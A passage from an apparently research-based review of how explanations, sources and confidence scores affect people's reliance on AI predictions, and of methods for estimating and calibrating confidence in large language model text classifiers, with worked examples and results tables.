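| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| With one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| With a paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Both confidence and explanations helped here. In the spoken test, confidence raised accuracy by 10.9 points over the answer alone, and one sentence of evidence added another 7.5. People who heard a paragraph did not do significantly better than those given only confidence, but people who read a paragraph on screen did best. Listeners can't skim a passage or easily go back to a detail, so a long one takes more effort to check.

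González and colleagues favoured the explanations by removing questions where the answer was right but the passage shown with it didn't justify it. In real use, such a passage might make people reject a right answer. Still, the task is closer to selective prediction than the sentiment experiments are, because people only had to decide whether to accept an answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separates the effect of explanations from that of sources. In this experiment, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, or both, but none included a confidence score. The last column below applies the formula for final accuracy to a 90% accurate model, assuming people would follow it just as often.

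| Answer shown with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy | If the model were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible than the true ones. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But if the model were more than about 75% accurate, explanations alone would lead to more right decisions than sources alone, because people would agree with the model more often and it would usually be right.

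People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who chose to check may have been more careful in other ways, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

Explanations could also expose an error by contradicting the answer. In one explanation, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

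### Do explanations persuade people or help them check?

These results support two interpretations. One is that explanations make people agree with a model whether or not it is right. The other, which *In Search of Verifiability* also defends, is that explanations help when they make it easier for a person to check the answer.

The results for beer reviews, LSAT questions and longer explanations from language models fit the persuasion reading. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also fits it. The study asked people for a decision before they saw a model's answer, after they saw it, and again after an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% with the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose during the experiment. Participants knew that the model had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The published test statistics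 imply a small sample of about 27 participants.

The interpretation based on checking better explains the results for the Wikipedia passages, the sources and the contradictory explanations. It can also explain why highlights added nothing on the reviews. People needed only about 17 seconds to label a review, so they could already check a prediction quickly by reading the text. An argument about an LSAT question can take as much effort to check as the question takes to answer. Among participants who mentioned using explanations, about 17% on the reviews said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, compared with 2% on the LSAT.

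However, difficulty in checking doesn't by itself explain why people did worse with explanations when the model was wrong, since they could have ignored the explanations. Being able to check doesn't remove the persuasive effect either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people followed 68.2% of wrong answers when they saw only sources, and 76.9% when they saw an explanation with the same sources. The two readings are therefore compatible. Explanations tend to increase agreement, and people need an easy way to discover errors to counteract that.

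Word attributions seldom help people judge whether a prediction can be trusted. They highlight words the reader can already see, and, unlike the simulated users in LIME's first test, real readers don't know in advance which words to distrust.

A small medical study suggests that even experts can't always use explanations to spot a model's mistakes. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge 36 lung nodules with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. The explanations rated features that radiologists use, such as how sharp a nodule's edge is, and sometimes added example images. With the fullest explanations, the radiologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. But they saw only one slice of each nodule instead of the three-dimensional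 scan they normally examine, so they couldn't check the model's answer in their usual way.

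## Large language models as classifiers: probabilities, stated confidence and written reasons

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The user writes a prompt that contains the text and a list of labels, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model has no output layer with one number per label, so users usually take its confidence from the probability of the label's token, a confidence figure that the model writes in its answer, or the agreement among repeated answers.

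### Three confidence figures for one review

Suppose a model is prompted to label the review "The acting is superb, but the plot never gets going" as "positive" or "negative". Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the first token of its answer, it gives 0.56 to "positive", 0.14 to "negative" and the remaining 0.30 to other tokens, such as "The" or "Mixed". Dividing the probability of "positive" by the total for the two permitted labels gives a confidence of 0.56/0.70 = 0.80.

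If a label has several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied together. With $t_{k,m}$ for token $m$ of label $k$, the confidence in label $k$ is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{L_k}{\sum_j L_j}, \qquad L_k = \prod_m P(t_{k,m} \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{k,1},\dots,t_{k,m-1})$$

To get a stated confidence, the user asks the model for a label and a percentage, and the model might write "positive, 95%". The model generates the percentage in the same way as any other text, so it doesn't have to match the 0.80.

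To measure agreement, the user runs the prompt several times with random sampling and counts how many answers match. If each run on a review has a 0.80 chance of giving "positive", four runs have a 41% chance of all giving "positive" and the same chance of giving it exactly three times. The same review is therefore equally likely to get a confidence of 1.00 or 0.75.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which works like the temperature in temperature scaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the token probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94, and all ten runs give "positive" 55% of the time. For a clearer review with a token probability of 0.95, all ten runs agree on "positive" 97% of the time. Both reviews therefore often get a confidence of 100%, so agreement can't rank one above the other.

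When the model writes only a label, agreement across repeated runs is a coarse and noisy estimate of the token probability. Agreement may be more informative if the model reasons before answering, because each run can follow a different argument.

### Token probabilities against the alternatives

In the most recent comparison on text classification, token probabilities performed best. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven models with publicly available weights and 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets. These had between 3 and 151 labels and covered film-review sentiment, newsgroup topics, fact-checking and two collections of user requests. Methods based on token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and agreement. The choice of method seldom made a significant difference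 to accuracy.

Asking the model to choose a phrase, from "Not at all confident" (20%) to "Completely confident" (100%), gave the best-calibrated scores. But these scores were significantly worse at ranking, so a developer who chose a method by its calibration would have ended up with a score that worked poorly for deciding when to abstain.

Cook and Song expect classification to differ from question answering, the subject of most confidence research. In question answering, a model is often unsure because it lacks a fact. When it classifies the review above, it has all the facts but must decide whether good acting outweighs a slow plot.

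Three details of the experiment probably widened the gap. First, Cook and Song counted unreadable free-text answers as wrong and treated missing or unreadable confidence figures as 100%. This penalises stated confidence, whereas scoring the permitted labels directly can't produce an invalid answer. Second, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes ties common. Third, none of the models reasoned before answering.

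Token probabilities are harder to compare when labels differ in length. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.50, while "very" has 0.40 and is followed by "positive" with probability 0.95. Multiplying gives "very positive" a probability of 0.38, so "positive" scores higher. Some methods correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives "very positive" a score of $\sqrt{0.38} = 0.62$ and reverses the result. Cook and Song propose scoring only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. On the 77 labels for bank customers' requests, this removed 96% of the computing steps and worked about as well as scoring whole labels. Replacing the labels with single letters also preserved the ranking but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

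### When stated confidence takes only eight values

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so their users have to rely on stated confidence or agreement. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that these scores take very few distinct values. They asked Qwen3-32B to classify the 872 film-review sentences in the SST-2 test set and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and it stated 95% for more than half of its answers.

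Eight values allow few useful thresholds. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the predictions, and the rest were 97.9% accurate. The next threshold up rejected 39.7% and left 98.7% accuracy. A user who needs 98% must use the stricter threshold and reject about 140 more predictions. The published percentages imply that only seven of these were wrong and that the looser threshold missed the target by one error.

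Confidence scores that take few values can also distort the evaluation. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured performance by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC), which plots accuracy on the answered texts against the share of texts rejected. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the classifier rejects everything. Flat, the invented classifier that gives every prediction a score of 0.8, has only two points: 80% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.90, although the score can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 80% until a threshold changes it, which gives an area of 0.80, the same as for random scores. A perfect ranking would get about 0.98.

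Several widely used programs draw the straight line. The table shows how much this matters for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four tasks: SST-2, five-class film reviews, Yahoo Answers question topics, and the relevance of Amazon products to search queries. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Confidence score | AUARC, straight line | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC | Share of scores in the five commonest values | Cost |
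|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Stated | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Stated, with two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Stated, average of four runs | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated, weighted by digit probabilities | not given | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1% | 1.7 |

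Agreement ranks best of the first five methods when the points on the curve are joined by straight lines, but worst when they are joined by steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same change moved it from first to last of four methods. Using a scale from 0 to 9 didn't help either, because Qwen3-32B then gave only seven different values on SST-2.

The last row is Merdjanovska and colleagues' own method. When a model writes "95", it has also given probabilities to other digits, and the method averages over them:

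$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The confidence is $86 + 4 = 90$. Another review with a stated 95% might get 94 because the model gave the 9 a higher probability. On SST-2 the method produced 630 distinct values, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting only 28.1% of the predictions. Its AUROC was only 0.009 higher than that of the plain stated figure, so the main benefit is a wider choice of thresholds. The method needs token probabilities, which some services don't provide.

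In this table token probability ranks predictions worse than stated confidence does, the opposite of what Cook and Song found. One likely reason is the calculation. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe using the probability of the label the model wrote, without dividing it by the total probability of the permitted labels. The mixed review would then get 0.56 instead of 0.80, partly because the model might have started its answer with "The", which has nothing to do with sentiment. Merdjanovska and colleagues also used different tasks from Cook and Song, and had token probabilities for only one model. Until someone compares the two calculations on the same data, a developer should test both token probability and stated confidence on labelled texts.

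### Label probabilities that are worse than class frequencies

Token probabilities can rank predictions fairly well even when their values are very inaccurate. Estienne et al. compared the probabilities from two models with those of a baseline that ignores the text and always outputs the class frequencies. They divided each model's average negative log-likelihood by the baseline's, so a value above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than the class frequencies. They normalised the error rate similarly, dividing it by the error rate of always choosing the most common class.

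| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, errors | Llama 3.2 1B, probabilities | Qwen2.5 7B, errors | Qwen2.5 7B, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| AG News | 0.60 | 1.49 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.58 | 2.01 | 0.39 | 2.22 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.82 |
| Banking77 (customer requests) | 0.88 | 2.24 | 0.86 | 3.62 |

Both models chose labels better than the uninformed system on every dataset, yet their probabilities were worse than the class frequencies in seven of ten cases. Overconfidence can cause this. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common classes, gets 80% of texts right and always reports 0.999 confidence. Each error adds a loss of $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$, so the average loss is about 1.38. Always reporting the class frequency of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so the ratio of the two losses is 2. *Towards Universal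 Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) also describes language models as generally overconfident in classification.

Temperature scaling often wasn't enough to repair these probabilities. A version with a separate correction for each class worked much better:

$$\tilde q = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha \log q + \beta)$$

$q$ contains the original probabilities, $\alpha$ acts as $1/T$, and $\beta$ has one number per class. A model may give "positive" a higher probability simply because it is a more likely word, and $\beta$ can correct for that. If the correction triples the odds of "negative", the mixed review's 0.80 falls to 0.57. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the predicted label.

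After fine-tuning, a single temperature was the best correction, but it had to be fitted on texts that the model hadn't trained on. Estienne et al. fine-tuned a model on 70% of the labelled texts, fitted the temperature on the other 30%, then fine-tuned a new copy on all the texts and reused the temperature. Fitting it on the training texts would have changed nothing, because the model was already calibrated on them.

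### Comparing the calibration of models with different accuracies

Earlier chat models were also poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. The probabilities were consistently too high but tended to be lower on wrong answers. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a threshold for abstaining that clearly improved the models' scores when wrong answers lost points.

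Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83). The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21, and Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models aren't better calibrated. But with so few models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so accuracy and calibration error could still be substantially related.

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models from the same family and found that the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. They argue that much of this link follows from how ECE is calculated. If two overconfident models are equally confident, the more accurate one gets a lower ECE just by making fewer mistakes.

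They propose three ways to control for accuracy. One is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another is to have both models rate the same pool of answers. The third, which they recommend as the default, keeps all the questions but changes their weights. If model A's accuracy $a_A$ is higher than model B's accuracy $a_B$, A's right and wrong answers get the weights

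$$w_{\text{right}} = \frac{a_B}{a_A}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A}$$

Suppose A is 90% accurate and always has a confidence of 0.95, while B is 70% accurate and always has a confidence of 0.80. Their raw ECEs are 0.05 and 0.10, so A seems better calibrated. The weights are 0.78 for A's right answers and 3 for its wrong ones. They lower A's weighted accuracy to 70% and raise its ECE to 0.25, so B now seems better calibrated.

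Controlling for accuracy often changed the winner. It did so in up to 53% of comparisons between large and small models, depending on the method and measure, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without reasoning. All the experiments used question answering and reasoning tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to text classifiers.

Someone deciding whether to act on a model's confidence still needs the raw figure, not just the weighted one. If A always had a confidence of 0.90, it would be perfectly calibrated on the questions it actually receives, but its weighted ECE would be 0.20. The Balanced Brier Score has a similar drawback. Comparing AUROCs avoids the problem, because AUROC only compares right answers with wrong ones, so these weights don't change it.

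### Written reasons as evidence of correctness

A language model can also write an explanation, which a program can check against the text. Ye and Durrett tested whether such checks help find errors in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022). Their main model was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. One of their three tasks was classification on E-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people had written a reason for each label. The other two were question answering, one with short artificial passages and the other with HotpotQA questions and misleading paragraphs.

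They judged whether each explanation was factual, meaning that the input supports it, and consistent, meaning that the answer follows from it. Suppose a passage says that Mary knows Danielle, who is a student, and the question is who knows a student. The explanation "Thomas is a student and James knows Thomas, so the answer is James" is consistent but not factual.

Factuality was the better sign of a correct answer. On the artificial passages, 55% of InstructGPT's answers were right when it answered before explaining. Guessing that an answer was right whenever its explanation was factual was correct 90% of the time. On the HotpotQA questions, the same rule was correct 80% of the time, compared with 62% for assuming that every answer was right.

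On E-SNLI, the model's explanation fitted its label in 98.8% of cases, but only 62% of the labels were right. The model justified wrong labels almost as often as right ones, so a reader who checks only whether the explanation supports the label will miss nearly all the errors.

On the artificial passages, a program could check factuality exactly by looking for each sentence of the explanation in the passage. Ye and Durrett had it go through the model's five most probable answers and take the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For the other tasks they used a rough substitute, the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the input. On E-SNLI, they compared the explanation $E$ with the premise $P$ and added the result to the model's class probabilities $p$:

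$$v = \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}, \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

They fitted $W$ and $b$ on a small number of labelled examples. A second version used the probabilities without $v$, so comparing the two shows the effect of the explanation. The table gives the accuracy of the corrected labels, averaged over five sets of training examples.

| Labelled examples | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanation |
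|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| 64 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 96 | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 68.5% |

Accuracy was 59.4% without correction. With 128 examples, the probabilities accounted for 6.0 points of the improvement and the explanation for 3.1. With 32 examples, the explanation added nothing.

Even the 3.1 points may not reflect the quality of the explanations. In one example, the premise describes a toddler and a woman in a wheelchair, and the hypothesis calls her his grandmother. The correct label is neutral, and the human-written reason is "the woman may not be his grandmother". Only one of its seven words, "woman", occurs in the premise, so this sound explanation scores 0.14. Explanations for neutral labels often have to mention things the premise doesn't, so low overlap could indicate a neutral label rather than a bad explanation. Ye and Durrett say that factuality doesn't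 really apply to these explanations.

On HotpotQA, the overlap score raised the area under the coverage–accuracy curve from 64.4 to 68.8 with 64 labelled examples. The comparison with confidence is fair because rescaling a single probability can't change the order of the answers. However, the standard deviation was about 3 points, and the researchers had selected the questions so that InstructGPT got about half of them wrong.

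Using a better model helped more than the correction did. The later text-davinci-002 reached 75.6% on E-SNLI when it wrote its explanation before the label, with no error detector.

### Averaging over several explanations

An answer should be more trustworthy if every reasonable argument leads to it. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, turned this idea into a confidence score:

1. The model writes several explanations $e_1, \dots, e_N$ for a question $q$. Most of the tests used five.
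2. In a separate prompt, the model judges how well each explanation follows from the question, which gives a probability $\rho_n$.
3. The model reads the question with each explanation and gives new answer probabilities.
4. The confidence is the average of these probabilities, weighted by $\rho_n$:

$$\hat p(a \mid q) = \frac{\sum_n \rho_n\, p(a \mid q, e_n)}{\sum_n \rho_n}$$

For the mixed review, an explanation about the superb acting might have a weight of 0.9 and give "positive" a probability of 0.95. One about the plot might have a weight of 0.8 and give a probability of 0.25. A third, "reviews are always positive", might give 0.99 but have a weight of only 0.1. The weighted average is 0.64, compared with 0.73 for an unweighted average and 0.80 for the token probability without explanations.

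Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice questions, covering everyday knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. These are the average AUROCs:

| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Agreement, with reasoning | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Weighted explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |

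The method outperformed agreement slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by more with GPT-4 Turbo, but it didn't consistently improve calibration. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of the benefit came from reading the answer probabilities after each explanation. Weighting the explanations by the model's own judgement of them raised the average AUROC by only about 0.006.

Becker and Soatto did not test any text classification datasets. They suspect that weighted explanations have a smaller advantage on short questions that resemble classification, because token probability did slightly better on the everyday questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, however, weighted explanations raised the AUROC on the same questions from 0.755 to 0.875, one of the largest gains in the study. It is therefore unclear whether the method would help with sentiment or topic labels.

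### Reasoning before the label

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make token probability nearly useless as a confidence score. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model has usually settled on a label in its reasoning before it writes the answer, so the label's probability is probably close to 1 even if the model expressed many doubts along the way.

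Stated confidence changed little, from 0.661 to 0.659 with Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.707 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's AUARC for stated confidence rose from 0.771 to 0.794, but the AUARC for random scores rose more, from 0.665 to 0.716. Reasoning mainly made Claude more accurate, not better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

One way around the problem is to use the probabilities of all the tokens in the reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses 30 numbers to summarise how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, such as the average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, and trains classifiers to predict from them whether the final answer is right. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives its error detector only the sequence of token confidences, without the question,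 the reasoning text or the answer. A test of whether the written reasons themselves help would need a detector of this kind as its baseline, just as Ye and Durrett needed BowProp to isolate the effect of attributions.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) is the most relevant recent study of written reasons in text classification. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news stories and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained its labels. Patil also trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks and used their weights to find the words in each text that most supported or contradicted a label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the supporting words when its label was right and more of the contradicting words when it was wrong.

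This pattern might help an error detector, but it may only reflect disagreement between two classifiers. The experiment defined support relative to the linear classifier's label. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels a review negative and DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive because of "superb". The word then counts as contradicting, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's label. A detector could get much the same information by checking whether the two labels match, without reading the explanation. Patil's main analysis also has no comparison with a confidence score.

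No one appears to have tested whether written reasons help predict a current text classifier's errors beyond what token probabilities and stated confidence already provide. For classification, the most direct evidence is still the three-point gain on E-SNLI with a model from 2022.

### Do written reasons reflect what the model used?

A written reason can help predict errors even if it is unfaithful, but only a faithful one can show that a prediction has sound reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of language models' explanations is questionable. A model may give a coherent but misleading reason, and asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. The usual tests of faithfulness also have problems, because a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same text twice.

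*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its tests, other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, though even the best ones corrected only about a third of the mistakes made without an explanation. These explanations therefore contain some information about how a model decides, and the conclusion was the same for reasoning text. The test measures whether an explanation helps to predict the model's answer, which may itself be wrong.

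A user can also ask the model how the text would have to change for it to give a different label. For the mixed review, it might replace "superb" with "wooden". The user can then run the edited review to see whether the label changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), edits by larger models were more likely to change the label and to target the evidence that people considered important.

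When a prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and agreed better with human judgement, but changed the models' own decisions less often. Running the edited text back through the model is therefore a better check of whether the edit is faithful than judging how reasonable it looks.
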